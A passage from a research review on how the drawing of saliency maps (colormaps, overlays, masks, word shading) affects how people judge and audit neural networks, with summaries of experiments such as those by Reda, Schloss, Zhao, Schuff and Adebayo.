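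The medical students had to find every region where shear stress was below a certain level, not read values or compare maps. The midpoint of the red and black colormap lay near the border between low and normal shear stress, so the change of color nearly marked the regions they were looking for. The regions that students still missed in the flat version were mostly the smallest ones, with values close to that midpoint. Borkin and colleagues had also concluded from their interviews that red should mark the regions of greatest interest, because it catches the eye. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence for fitting a colormap to a known threshold, but weaker evidence against rainbow colormaps in general. A rainbow with a sharp change of color at the same threshold might have done well too.

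Clicking on a point at 750 feet instead requires matching one color to the legend. A rainbow colormap suits this task because it has many colors that are easy to tell apart, while order and uniformity don't help much.

Reda, in *Rainbow Colormaps*, later tested the trade-off directly. Each set now had six maps, and two of them were odd. One differed from the rest in its overall distribution of high and low values. The other differed only in the extent or orientation of some faint bean-shaped details. People could choose just one map, so their choice revealed which kind of difference had caught their attention. Among the trials in which people picked either of the odd maps, they picked the one with the different overall distribution

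- 87.2 percent of the time with JET,
- 77.8 percent with a diverging map from blue to orange,
- 59.6 percent with viridis, and
- 50.2 percent with a single-hue blue.

Reda estimated how strongly each colormap breaks up into separate colors by multiplying the number of nameable color groups by the average CIELAB distance between them. JET has six groups with an average distance of 132, for a score of 793. The single-hue blue has two groups and a score of 148.

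These four colormaps also differ in lightness, which could have caused the effect. In a second experiment, Reda used three versions of one colormap that get lighter at about the same rate but pass through different numbers of hues. The share of choices for the overall difference rose from about half with the fewest hues to 69 percent with more and 78.7 percent with the most. The number of distinct colors is therefore a better explanation than lightness.

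People using the single-hue blue colormap noticed both kinds of difference equally often but found fewer odd maps overall, so it would be an exaggeration to say that plain colormaps are good for detail. Because people could give only one answer, the percentages show only that those using JET seldom chose the beans, which they may still have seen.

A JET overlay should help an auditor judge whether a network relied mainly on the animal or on the background, because that depends on the overall distribution of the scores. But it may draw attention away from local details, such as the small highlight on a notch at the edge of a retina photograph that made Sundararajan and colleagues suspect a shortcut.

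Letting people switch between colormaps might avoid having to choose one. In Reda's third experiment, participants could press a key to change between the single-hue blue colormap and the blue-to-orange one. About half of the 70 participants switched regularly, and they found the odd map in 63.7 percent of trials, compared with 38.3 percent for the others. But participants decided for themselves whether to switch, and those who did also took longer, 23 seconds per trial instead of 16, so some of the difference may reflect effort. They passed the attention checks only slightly more often, though, 96 percent of the time compared with 91.

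### Which color means "more"

People can read a map's color scale backward even when they see every color clearly. In early studies, people shown maps without a legend generally assumed that darker areas stood for larger quantities, a tendency called the dark-is-more bias. Some researchers suspected that the cause was contrast with the background, in which case people should expect lighter colors to mean more on a dark background.

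Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations*, tested these explanations with invented data about animal sightings on another planet. The left half of each grid showed sightings early in the day, the right half showed sightings late in the day, and one half was darker than the other. A legend said either that darker meant more or that lighter meant more. The researchers timed how long people took to say whether there were more sightings early or late in the day. Faster answers under one legend mean that the legend matched what people already expected.

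On most backgrounds, people were faster when dark meant more, even if the background was black. The exception was a colormap that seemed to vary in opacity, which happens when its colors fade evenly from one strong color into the background color. People then also expect more opaque areas to mean more. On a light background the opaque areas are dark, so both biases lead people to expect dark to mean more, but on a dark background the opaque areas are light, and the opaque-is-more bias can cancel or even reverse the preference for dark.

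Suppose a heatmap runs from black for low scores to bright yellow for high ones and is laid over a photograph at constant opacity. If the photograph is dark, like most of an X-ray, the black end blends into it and the yellow end looks opaque. The opacity bias then favors the correct reading and the darkness bias favors the wrong one, so the outcome depends on which is stronger. If the photograph is light, the yellow end almost disappears and the black end stands out, so both biases suggest that the least important regions matter most. A designer could avoid this on light photographs by making high scores dark and letting low scores fade out completely.

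JET gives little help either way. Its two ends are both dark, so readers have to know that red means high.

The shape of a heatmap may also affect how people read it. Grad-CAM usually produces a few rounded blobs with the highest scores in the middle, and people might take the center of a blob for the maximum whatever its color. Sibrel, Rathore and colleagues (2020), in *The relation between color and spatial structure for interpreting colormap data visualizations*, call this the hotspot-is-more bias and tested it in four experiments. In the first, they found no sign of it, and people still read darker colors as larger values. The bias appeared only when hotspots reliably marked the larger values and stood out, with high contrast and little noise. Even then, when the hotspot was the maximum, people answered faster if it was dark than if it was light.

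Smooth saliency maps meet both conditions, so most people will probably read a bright blob correctly, though a little more slowly than a dark one. The bias would cause problems when a blob means something else. For example, in a map that shows evidence against a class, people could mistake a compact region of strongly negative scores for the network's main reason for its answer.

Schoenlein, Sidibe and Schloss (2026), in *Understanding the opaque-is-more bias and saturated-is-more bias*, found that people expected more opaque areas to mean more even when lightness was held constant. They also found that people expect more saturated, or vivid, colors to mean more. A red highlight on a gray scan should therefore look important even if it is no darker or lighter than the tissue around it.

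Most of these results are response times, not errors. The timed experiments always included a legend, and in their first experiment Sibrel and colleagues excluded anyone who answered fewer than 90 percent of the questions correctly. An unexpected scale slowed these careful readers. The timed experiments cannot show how often such a scale leads people to wrong answers when a heatmap has no legend or they forget to check it, although older studies without legends suggest that people would often follow their expectations.

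### Experts and novices

Christen, Brugger and Fabrikant (2021), in *Susceptibility of domain experts to color manipulation*, reported that color choices affect how even professionals read data. They compared neuroimaging experts, experts in map design and laypeople, with 134 people in each group. They matched the two expert groups on age, gender and experience, and the laypeople on age and gender. Everyone saw brain scans and land-use maps in one of eight versions, each pairing one of four colormaps with a black or white background.

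The first task measured trust. People saw one scan described as showing a healthy brain and another described as showing a dead brain, and rated on an eight-point scale how well each image supported the claim. In the second task, they placed three intermediate states, such as a vegetative state, between those extremes. People did similar tasks about ecosystems with the land-use maps.

Christen and colleagues then calculated how far people's answers lay from the average. For brain scans, the neuroimaging experts had the largest spread, 7.34, compared with 5.87 for the map experts and 5.73 for laypeople. The difference came from the trust ratings. For the land-use maps, the three groups did not differ significantly in overall spread. The background made no significant difference for either kind of image.

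Christen and colleagues concluded from this that color influences experts more than novices. The spread in responses is a poor measure of that influence because it grows whenever people disagree, for any reason. It also cannot show that experts were less accurate, since there was no right answer to compare responses with. Neuroimaging experts may have strong and differing views on whether a scan can prove brain death, while laypeople may accept the caption. The researchers acknowledge that laypeople may have felt too inexperienced to question the experts' claims about the brain.

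The average trust ratings are more informative about color:

| Colormap | Neuroimaging experts, brain scans | Map experts, brain scans | Neuroimaging experts, land use | Map experts, land use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 6.17 | 6.29 | 5.91 | 4.99 |
| Black-red-yellow ("heated body") | 5.15 | 6.72 | 5.20 | 5.28 |
| Light to dark | 4.76 | 6.44 | 5.17 | 4.63 |
| Blue-white-red | 4.85 | 6.46 | 4.87 | 4.92 |

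Neuroimaging experts trusted a brain scan in rainbow colors about 1.4 points more than the same scan in shades from light to dark. Map experts' trust in the brain scans differed by at most 0.4 points between colormaps. Rainbow colors are close to standard for this type of scan, so the neuroimaging experts may have trusted what they were used to. But familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because years of experience with images did not predict how much people's answers varied.

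Training did little to protect map experts from trusting the rainbow colormap. They rated it the least suitable of the four colormaps, as their textbooks recommend, yet trusted rainbow images more than those ratings would have predicted. Neuroimaging experts reported relying on their software's default settings more often than map experts did. A developer who always sees heatmaps in a software library's default colors could come to trust those colors in the same way, though the study did not include heatmaps of neural networks.

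### Whether pictures persuade by themselves

A broader worry is that any scientific-looking picture makes a claim more believable. In *Seeing Is Believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave students short articles about brain research that contained faulty reasoning. One article argued that watching television improves math skills because both activities activate the same part of the brain. Students rated the reasoning somewhat higher when the article came with a brain image than with a bar graph or no picture.

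The finding became popular but did not replicate well. After failing to build on it, Michael, Newman and colleagues repeated the original study in ten experiments with almost 2,000 people, reported in *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013). When they combined their data with the original results, the brain image had little or no influence.

So there is no good reason to assume that a heatmap persuades people merely by being colorful and technical. However, the brain images added nothing to the argument, whereas a saliency map is supposed to be the evidence. If Yang and colleagues are right, people compare a saliency map with the one they would have drawn themselves and are persuaded when the two agree. The replications did not test that kind of persuasion. They also do not conflict with Christen and colleagues, who compared pictures in different colors and had no condition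 without a picture.

### From colored data to saliency maps

The results transfer best when the saliency map is shown beside the photograph instead of on top of it. It is then an ordinary colored map, so the usual findings on legends, color names and simultaneous contrast should apply. In an overlay, the photograph changes the map's colors. Suppose a designer uses a grayscale colormap, where brightness equals the score, and blends it half and half with the photograph. A score of 0.9 over a black pixel gives a brightness of 0.45, while a score of 0.4 over a white pixel gives 0.70. The less important pixel looks much brighter, which violates the lightness order that experts recommend.

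Hue survives blending somewhat better, at least on gray images, where red still looks reddish over any shade. This may be a practical reason to use colorful overlays on X-rays, but the advantage doesn't extend to color photographs, where a red highlight on a red car is easy to miss. The research on opacity is similarly limited because Schloss and colleagues used plain backgrounds. A photograph has light and dark areas, so the same highlight can look solid in one place and faint in another.

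The rainbow colormap's advantage for reading exact values may matter little when a designer normalizes each saliency map separately, because 0.75 in one map is then not comparable with 0.75 in another. In the terrain experiments, 750 feet meant the same thing on every map. Using a shared scale for the saliency maps would restore the advantage.

Spotting the odd map out is closer to some auditing tasks. An auditor may compare maps from several versions of a network, or from a trained network and a randomized one, as in the dispute over sanity checks. If all the maps use the same scale, a colormap with many hues could make an overall change easier to notice. A plainer colormap is probably safer for finding a small suspicious highlight in one image. But this is a guess until someone varies the colors of real saliency maps, because readers of data maps only had to judge what was in the data,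 not what a network had done with it.

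## Controlled experiments that change only how an explanation is drawn

The most direct test of whether drawing matters is to show people the same attribution scores in different displays and compare their answers. Few experiments do this perfectly. Some also change the attribution method, and others give one group more information than another. Most measure whether people approve of an attribution map, how important a word looks to them, or how much they trust the network. Fewer measure whether people judge the network correctly, which is what an audit depends on.

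### Masks, contours and heatmaps

Zhao and colleagues came closest to changing nothing but the drawing. They calculated Grad-CAM maps for photographs and drew them in three styles:

- A binary mask shows only the pixels that score above a threshold.
- A contour display draws five lines, each connecting points with the same score, like the height lines on a hiking map.
- A heatmap colors every pixel, from dark for low scores through red to yellow for high ones.

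The 90 participants were 49 people from an online recruitment service and 41 college students. Each saw only one style, with 30 people per style. In each of 60 trials, a participant looked at nine versions of one map and selected every one that captured a particular object in the photograph. The versions used the same scores but differed in the threshold for masks, the lowest line for contours, and the clipping range for heatmaps.

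The researchers then related the number of approved versions to the overlap between the map and the object. They thresholded the map halfway between its lowest and highest scores to get a highlighted region S, and compared it with the region G that the object occupies:

overlap = area of (S ∩ G) / area of (S ∪ G).

The numerator is the area both regions cover, and the denominator is the area at least one covers. The result is 0 if the regions do not overlap and 1 if they match perfectly.

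Approval rose with overlap in all three styles, but almost twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. An increase of 0.1 in overlap added about 0.85 approved versions out of nine for contours, 0.80 for heatmaps and 0.44 for masks (slopes of 8.53, 7.96 and 4.36). Contours and heatmaps did not differ significantly. Style had no significant effect on its own, which fits the researchers' expectation that no drawing style can win approval for a map that barely overlaps the object.

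The slopes probably differ because a mask hides differences among the scores above its threshold, while a contour display and a heatmap show them. Suppose the scores are 0.9 on a dog's head, 0.6 on its body and 0.3 on the grass around it. A mask with a threshold of 0.2 covers the dog and the grass alike. In a contour display that starts at 0.2, only the outermost line encloses the grass, and further lines inside it surround the dog. In a heatmap, the grass is darker than the dog. People can therefore treat the grass as unimportant in the contour display and the heatmap, but not in the mask.

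One of the study's examples fits this explanation. For the same map of a polar bear, a participant who saw heatmaps approved six versions, while one who saw masks approved three. The first seems to have ignored the dimmer areas around the bear and a dark gap at its waist that, in the masks, split the bear in two.

People also approved more versions of a map when it spilled past the object (an average of 3.59 of the nine) than when it missed much of the object (2.41). Maps that spilled over got 4.24 approvals as contours and 3.90 as heatmaps, but only 2.63 as masks, so people probably tolerated the spill partly because they could discount dimmer areas. They could not make up for a missing part in the same way, because the map gave it a low score. The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers asked participants to check whether the highlighted regions covered the object, stayed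 mostly within it, and included its most characteristic parts. Two of these three criteria favor maps that cover more.

This tolerance could be a problem in an audit. The researchers counted a map as spilling only if at least three quarters of its highlighted area (the area scoring above the halfway point) lay outside the object. A network that relies heavily on the background would produce such maps. An auditor who is satisfied once the highlighting covers the dog could miss that the network is also using the grass.

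People also preferred higher thresholds for maps that spilled past the object, which shrank the highlighted region toward it. When a map covered too little, they preferred lower thresholds, which enlarged the region. A designer who adjusts the threshold until a map looks right can therefore make poor alignment look good without changing the scores. Zhao and colleagues built a prototype tool that predicts how likely people are to approve each setting, to help designers anticipate readers' reactions. They stress that it does not identify the best setting, but someone could also use its predictions to choose the most flattering one.

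The experiment has limits as evidence about audits. Participants judged whether a map fit an object, not whether the network was right or what it relied on. Some maps were even for labels that were only the network's second to fifth guesses. Participants also compared nine versions side by side, because early trials with one version at a time gave erratic answers that depended on the order in which the versions appeared. Auditors usually see a single version, so their approval may be less consistent than these results suggest.

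The comparison between styles isn't perfectly even either. Masks and contours each have one adjustable setting, while heatmaps have two, so nine heatmaps don't sample the possible drawings in the same way as nine masks. The difference between contours and masks is more convincing, because the outermost contour line follows the edge of the mask with the same threshold, and a contour display mainly adds the lines inside it.

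### Shaded words

Explanations of networks that process text usually shade each word according to its attribution score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues tested whether people read the shading as intended in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022). They showed each of 50 online workers 150 sentences from English reviews, with the words shaded in red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to a program that classified the review's sentiment, on a scale from 1 to 7.

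The scores were random, and every participant got a different set. The words' meaning and length therefore had no connection to their shading, and people's ratings should have depended only on the color. Color did have by far the largest effect, but ratings also varied with several irrelevant traits:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. The display colored a box around each word, so an eight-letter word had four times as much red as a two-letter word with the same score.
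- **Sentence length.** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- **Emotional content.** Strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings than their color justified.
- **Rank within the sentence.** A word seemed less important if other words in the sentence were darker.
- **Time.** Ratings crept upward over the course of the 150 sentences.

The effect of emotional content suggests that people partly rated words by how much they would have relied on them themselves. One participant gave a red period a rating of only 3, unsure why a period would matter. This resembles the theory that readers of saliency maps expect a network to reason as they do. Such an expectation would be a serious handicap in an audit, because relying on punctuation is the kind of fault an auditor should notice.

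Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a program that supposedly checked facts. Word length, sentence length and time again affected the ratings, but rank did not. Capitalization also affected them, and words in all capitals got the highest ratings. In a third experiment, with 60 people, the researchers replaced the random scores with integrated gradients from a real sentiment classifier. Word length and rank affected these ratings, but sentence length and time did not. Word length was the only irrelevant trait that distorted ratings in all three experiments.

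The third experiment also tested two remedies. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with corrected shading and 50 with a small bar for each word instead of shading. To correct the shading, the researchers used their statistical model from the first experiment, which uses a word's color, length and other traits to predict how important it will seem. An algorithm then made repeated small adjustments, lightening words that people would probably overrate and darkening those they would probably underrate.

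Bars eliminated the effect of word length, presumably because every word got the same drawing area regardless of its length. The corrected shading eliminated the upward drift over time but replaced the original word-length distortion with a different one that was about as strong. Most of the other distortions remained with both remedies. The researchers had expected bars to fix the effect of rank, since readers can compare each bar with a visible minimum and maximum, but the effect remained.

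Bars look like the better choice for audits, partly because they fixed the most consistent distortion. Corrected shading gives different colors to words with identical scores, which could mislead an auditor who compares colors carefully and conflicts with the principle of graphical integrity that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for saliency maps. The correction also depends on a model built from online workers' ratings, and experienced auditors may not share those workers' habits.

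In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the shading of one word affects how people read the next. In "New York", for example, a dark "New" might make a lighter "York" seem more important than its own color indicates. They collected ratings on 150 Wikipedia sentences from 100 people, of whom 64 saw random scores and 36 saw scores from SHAP, a widely used attribution method.

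With random scores, a moderately shaded word seemed more important when the word to its left was darker and belonged to the same phrase. A darker but unrelated word to its left made it seem less important by contrast. With SHAP scores, the effect within phrases came from the word to the right instead, and its direction depended on how dark the rated word was. The researchers suspect this is because SHAP scores of nearby words depend on each other.

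The evidence for these neighbor effects is weaker than the evidence for word length, which the follow-up reproduced with both kinds of scores. In the experiment with random scores, the four tests of left and right neighbors inside and outside phrases gave p-values of 0.002, 0.038, 0.049 and 0.578, so only one effect was clear and two were borderline. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as a proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting. That is enough to justify their doubts about whether word-by-word shading is the right format, but designing a correction for neighboring words would be premature.

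None of these experiments shows whether the distortions lead to wrong conclusions about a network. People rated single words and did not have to decide whether the program was reliable. With random scores, there was no real explanation to draw conclusions from.

### Overlays, outlines and trust

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended, among other things, that a map have clear shapes and that viewers be able to see both the map and the photograph. In *Designing for Confidence*, Karran, Demazure and colleagues (2022) tested how clarity and placement affect people's trust in an image classifier. They used three drawings: a cloud of green points marking individual pixels, a heatmap, and outlines around the most important areas. Each appeared either on top of the photograph or on a black background. The main experiment thus varied whether the map covered the photograph, although the researchers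 describe this as presentation order.

In the main experiment, 206 online participants each rated 48 cases. Each case consisted of a photograph, the network's label for it, one of the six visualizations, and a second photograph of the same type of object. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the system would identify the second photograph correctly. These ratings measure confidence in the system, whereas the calibration studies discussed earlier concern people's confidence in their own judgments.

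Placing the map on the photograph raised the average rating from 4.55 to 5.01. Ratings averaged 5.27 when the network's label for the first photograph was right and 4.29 when it was wrong. The map's placement therefore affected ratings almost half as much as the label's correctness did, even though it provided no information about how good the network was.

The cloud of points inspired the most confidence, scoring 4.85, followed by the heatmap at 4.77 and the outlines at 4.73. The researchers had expected the outlines, the clearest drawing, to score highest. The differences came entirely from the black background, where the points scored about 0.2 higher than the other two. On the photograph, all three scored almost the same.

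Karran and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the points' advantage. On a black background, the points still show the shape of a monkey's head, while the heatmap and the outlines are too abstract to recognize. If they are right, people trusted the network more because they could recognize the animal. That would be a poor reason to trust it, since the dispute over randomized networks showed that some maps trace an object's shape even when the network has learned nothing useful.

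The comparison between drawings is flawed because the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and the points and outlines came from integrated gradients, so the heatmaps differed in their attribution scores as well as their appearance. Only the points and outlines, which differed by 0.12, used the same attribution method. The evidence for the placement effect is stronger because each drawing appeared in both positions, though the background still differed slightly, with color photographs under the heatmaps and grayscale ones under the points and outlines.

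A second experiment measured the pupils of 19 people, since pupils widen with mental effort. Maps on the photograph took less effort to process than maps on a black background, but the reduced effort did not explain the higher confidence. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest connection between effort and confidence.

Whether higher confidence in the network is good here depends on whether overlays raised it only after correct labels or after wrong ones too. About 22 percent of the labels that participants saw in the main experiment were wrong. Karran and colleagues adjust for whether the label was correct but report no test of whether the overlays' effect differed between correct and wrong labels. They treat greater confidence as a goal for designers, which makes sense for a company that wants people to use its system but less sense for an audit, where confidence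 should depend on the evidence.

### Whether people judge the network more accurately

Labarta and colleagues asked 455 online participants to judge whether a network's answers were right. Each participant judged 16 photographs shown with heatmaps from one attribution method, in three colormaps: one running from blue through white to red, a softer blue-to-red one called Coolwarm, and Cividis, designed for people with color vision deficiencies. Participants' accuracy was 51.4 percent, barely better than guessing and far below their reported confidence.

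The average hides how people arrived at their answers. The paper reports a recall of 0.696 and a specificity of 0.332 but does not define either term. Recall normally means the share of positive cases that people identify as positive, and specificity the share of negative cases that they identify as negative. "Positive" could mean that the network was right or that it made an error, which leads to two readings:

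| | If "positive" means a right output | If "positive" means a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 69.6% | 33.2% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 66.8% | 30.4% |
| Difference | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |

Depending on the reading, people either accepted or rejected about two thirds of all outputs. On both readings, they treated right and wrong outputs almost alike, so the heatmaps hardly helped them tell the two apart.

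The numbers also suggest how often the network was wrong. When half of the outputs are right,

accuracy = 1/2 + (a₁ − a₂)/2,

where a₁ is the share of right outputs that people accept and a₂ is the share of wrong ones. Under the first reading, this gives 0.5 + 0.028/2 = 0.514, exactly the reported accuracy, so about half of the outputs in the study were probably wrong.

For each colormap, Labarta and colleagues compared the accuracy of 78 people who reported a visual impairment with that of 377 who did not, and found no significant difference. They conclude that the colormaps affected people's experience but not their accuracy. Their published tests do not support the claim about accuracy, because none of them compares one colormap with another. Participants overall may still have been more accurate with some colormaps than with others.

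People with visual impairments were less confident, however, and the gap was larger with Cividis than with the blue-white-red map, even though Cividis is supposed to be more accessible. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap between the groups), the gap was 0.30 for blue-white-red, 0.46 for Cividis and 0.52 for Coolwarm. With groups of 377 and 78 people, a gap of 0.46 should have a p-value far below the reported 0.0016, so the results for Cividis and Coolwarm probably come from fewer people than the paper lists. This makes the ranking of the colormaps uncertain.

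The study also cannot show that heatmaps cause overconfidence, because every participant saw a heatmap in every trial. People might have been just as overconfident judging the photographs alone.

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports a better test of how drawing affects accuracy. In it, 631 people predicted which of two labels a network had given to each of about 150 photographs. One group saw no saliency maps, another saw maps as a semi-transparent JET overlay, and a third saw photographs with the unimportant areas blurred. The overlay and the blur used the same type of scores.

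The blur looks very different from a JET overlay because it leaves the important areas untouched and removes detail everywhere else. The researchers still found no significant difference between the two groups, so they combined them for their main analysis. About 200 people saw each version. Judging by how much participants varied in one of the groups that saw maps, a comparison of this size would usually detect a difference of about three percentage points in accuracy. It could have missed a smaller effect, or opposite changes in spotting errors and recognizing right answers that canceled out.

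Adding a map made people better at predicting the network's errors and worse at predicting its right answers. The clearest figures come from a group that saw maps with helpful example images. It correctly predicted 44.0 percent of the network's errors and 78.9 percent of its right answers, compared with 32.5 and 85.3 percent in a group without explanations. Overall accuracy was 55.0 percent with explanations and 49.8 percent without, but two thirds of the network's answers in the experiment were wrong, which favored people who were more suspicious. If the network were right nine times out of ten, the same rates would lower accuracy from 80.0 to 75.4 percent, but the explanations could still be worthwhile in an audit because people would catch more errors.

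Changing how an explanation is drawn can have a large effect when it also changes what people can recognize. In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), 33 research laboratory staff members identified leaves with help from a classifier that was right about 70 percent of the time. The classifier was a support vector machine, which is simpler than a neural network. To explain its answer, the display showed similar leaves from the training data, either as photographs or as rose charts, in which each petal stands for one measured property, such as elongation. It arranged these examples as a grid, a tree or a network of linked examples. Each participant worked with every combination and with no explanation, deciding in each case whether to follow the classifier.

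The researchers measured appropriate trust, defined as following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, which this report calls accuracy. It was 1.9 standard deviations higher with photographs than with rose charts, a very large effect for this kind of experiment. People who saw photographs accepted fewer wrong recommendations and rejected fewer right ones. They were also more confident, and in this case the added confidence accompanied better decisions.

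Drawing alone does not explain this result, because a photograph of a leaf shows much more than the 14 properties in a rose chart, including details that the classifier never used. People could use the photographs to compare the leaves themselves and decide whether the recommendation looked right. Participants also learned after each decision whether the classifier had been correct, which auditors normally do not. The rose charts were closer to what the classifier used, yet people made worse decisions with them. A display can therefore help people check an answer while showing them less about how the program reached it.

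Comparing the three layouts is fairer because they all showed the same examples, although the tree and the network also showed links between the examples. With photographs, people made about equally good decisions in all three layouts but found the grid most helpful. With rose charts, they made better decisions with the tree than with the grid, even though they found the grid easier to understand. As in the study of artery diagrams, people did not reliably prefer the display that worked best.

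*Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024) studies a diagnostic task in which people look for fractures in X-rays of the spine. The researchers varied the coloring of heatmaps and their granularity, meaning whether they highlight lower-level or higher-level features of the image. They measured both diagnostic accuracy and users' opinions of the maps, which makes it possible to see whether more satisfying maps are also more effective. Only coloring is purely a drawing choice, because maps with different granularity take their scores from different features and can differ in content even when drawn the same way. Famiglini and colleagues also propose that designers choose displays based on the strength of the evidence for them instead of opinion and reputation.

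### Accuracy or agreement?

The evidence that how an explanation is drawn affects agreement and trust is fairly strong. People approved of overlapping maps more readily when the maps were drawn as contours or heatmaps than as masks, overlays raised trust in the classifier, and longer words seemed more important than shorter ones with the same shading. These effects appeared in different tasks, and the word-length effect appeared in several separate experiments, but they are usually modest. An overlay shifted trust by less than half a point on a seven-point scale, and color still determined most of how important a word seemed.

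The evidence that how an explanation is drawn affects accuracy by itself is much weaker. The comparison of JET with blur found no difference, and the leaf experiment found differences between layouts only with rose charts, where they were moderate. These results agree with Müller's finding that the choice of explanation method and related factors had surprisingly little impact on performance.

These experiments do not rule out an effect of drawing on accuracy. A display can only help people find the right answer if the scores contain information about it. In the study by Labarta and colleagues, people hardly did better than chance, so the heatmaps may not have shown whether the network was right. In that case, a better colormap could not have helped, and accuracy was already too close to chance for a worse one to lower it much. Drawing could affect accuracy more when the scores reveal a fault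 but the display makes it hard to see, for example when clipping removes a small highlight at the edge of a scan. None of these experiments tested such a case by planting a known fault, confirming that it was visible in the scores, and then changing only the picture.

Judging a network also differs from judging one output, because an auditor looks at many photographs and may stop once the network seems reliable. A display that makes people slightly more trusting could therefore end an audit early, even if it doesn't change their answer about any single photograph. In the artery experiment, people with the rainbow colormap stopped earlier and missed more. The saliency map studies fixed the number of cases in advance, so they could not detect whether a reassuring display leads people to stop too soon.

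## Controlled experiments on whether saliency maps help people catch a faulty model

Other experiments do use planted faults, but most keep the saliency map's design fixed because they test the more basic question of whether people judge a network better with a map than without one.

### Picture or caption

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed in each image. In one training set the word always named the object, and in another it was always random, such as "rabbit" on a picture of a cab. A network trained on the first set could get every answer right from the caption alone. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had been using the picture. For cabs, every network relied more on the picture than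 on the caption, even the one trained with captions that were always correct.

Fifty online workers then used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, which covered the three classes and two kinds of map, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker looked at four images with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. The workers were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were very confident in a similar share of their right and wrong answers.

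The maps influenced the workers, although the average doesn't show it. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other kind did not, so two auditors who chose different methods could have reached opposite conclusions about the same network. For the cab network with reliable captions, people wrongly thought the caption mattered more.

Everyone in this experiment saw maps, so it cannot show whether the maps helped or hurt. The result may also depend on the two methods used, since both score individual pixels and tend to produce speckled maps. Müller describes a later experiment in which Achtibat and colleagues asked people whether a network relied on an artifact in the data. Grad-CAM helped, but people given integrated gradients did no better than chance.

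Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which gives a number instead of a map. The auditor picks a concept, such as "caption", and collects images that contain it. A simple classifier learns to separate the network's internal activations for these images from its activations for random images. The direction v that separates them represents the concept. The score for a class is

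TCAV = (images of the class for which ∇h · v > 0) / (all images of the class),

where ∇h is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. In words, it is the share of images whose class score would rise if the activations moved slightly toward the concept. In the caption experiment, these scores closely matched what the networks had used. The auditor does have to think of captions before TCAV can test for them.

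### Recommending a defective network

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants looked at photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the network's labels and saliency maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. Some networks were sound. Others had one of four faults: they had learned to rely on the background, had trained on wrong labels, had lost the weights of their top layer, or had to classify breeds that were not in their training data.

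The median ratings for three of these conditions were:

| | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound network | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People rated most of the faulty networks lower, but seldom because of the maps. They rejected the networks with wrong training labels, lost weights or unfamiliar breeds because they could see that the answers were wrong. The maps mattered mainly for the network that relied on the background. Most people who judged that network said the map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. Even so, they rejected it less firmly than the others, and some still recommended it.

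The researchers also checked how much the maps could have revealed. They trained a separate network on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo, and it learned to classify images by their background alone. They compared its maps with the map expected from a network that relies on the background, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. All 15 attribution methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. For wrongly labeled training images, however, the maps looked much the same whether the network had learned the right or wrong label, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

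So the maps clearly showed the background fault, but they held little trace of the label fault that any choice of colors could have brought out. If the maps of the dog-breed network were as clear, people who had trouble with the background fault saw that the highlight was in the wrong place but were unsure whether that was a reason not to sell the network.

Participants' reliance on labels may be specific to this task. Many people can tell when a network mislabels a common dog breed, and the researchers say it is unclear whether participants would still rely on the labels in a field they know nothing about.

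### A shortcut nobody suspects

An auditor who already suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag in X-rays knows where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help people who have no such suspicion, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used the same rating scale with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned one group, but not the other, that the network might rely on an irrelevant cue. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a ranking of the training images that most influenced the answer, or only the network's predictions.

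| Median rating | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only predictions were willing to recommend the faulty network. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was one point lower, at the middle of the scale, and the warning did not lower it further. Only people who saw both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. The training images made people equally doubtful about both networks.

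Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps were ineffective because people did not clearly reject the faulty network. Müller counts the same study as evidence of a benefit because people with maps were less willing to recommend the network. Both descriptions fit the median ratings. Which one matters more depends on what happens after a lukewarm rating. Such a rating is useful if it leads to further tests, but not if the company sells the network unless someone objects.

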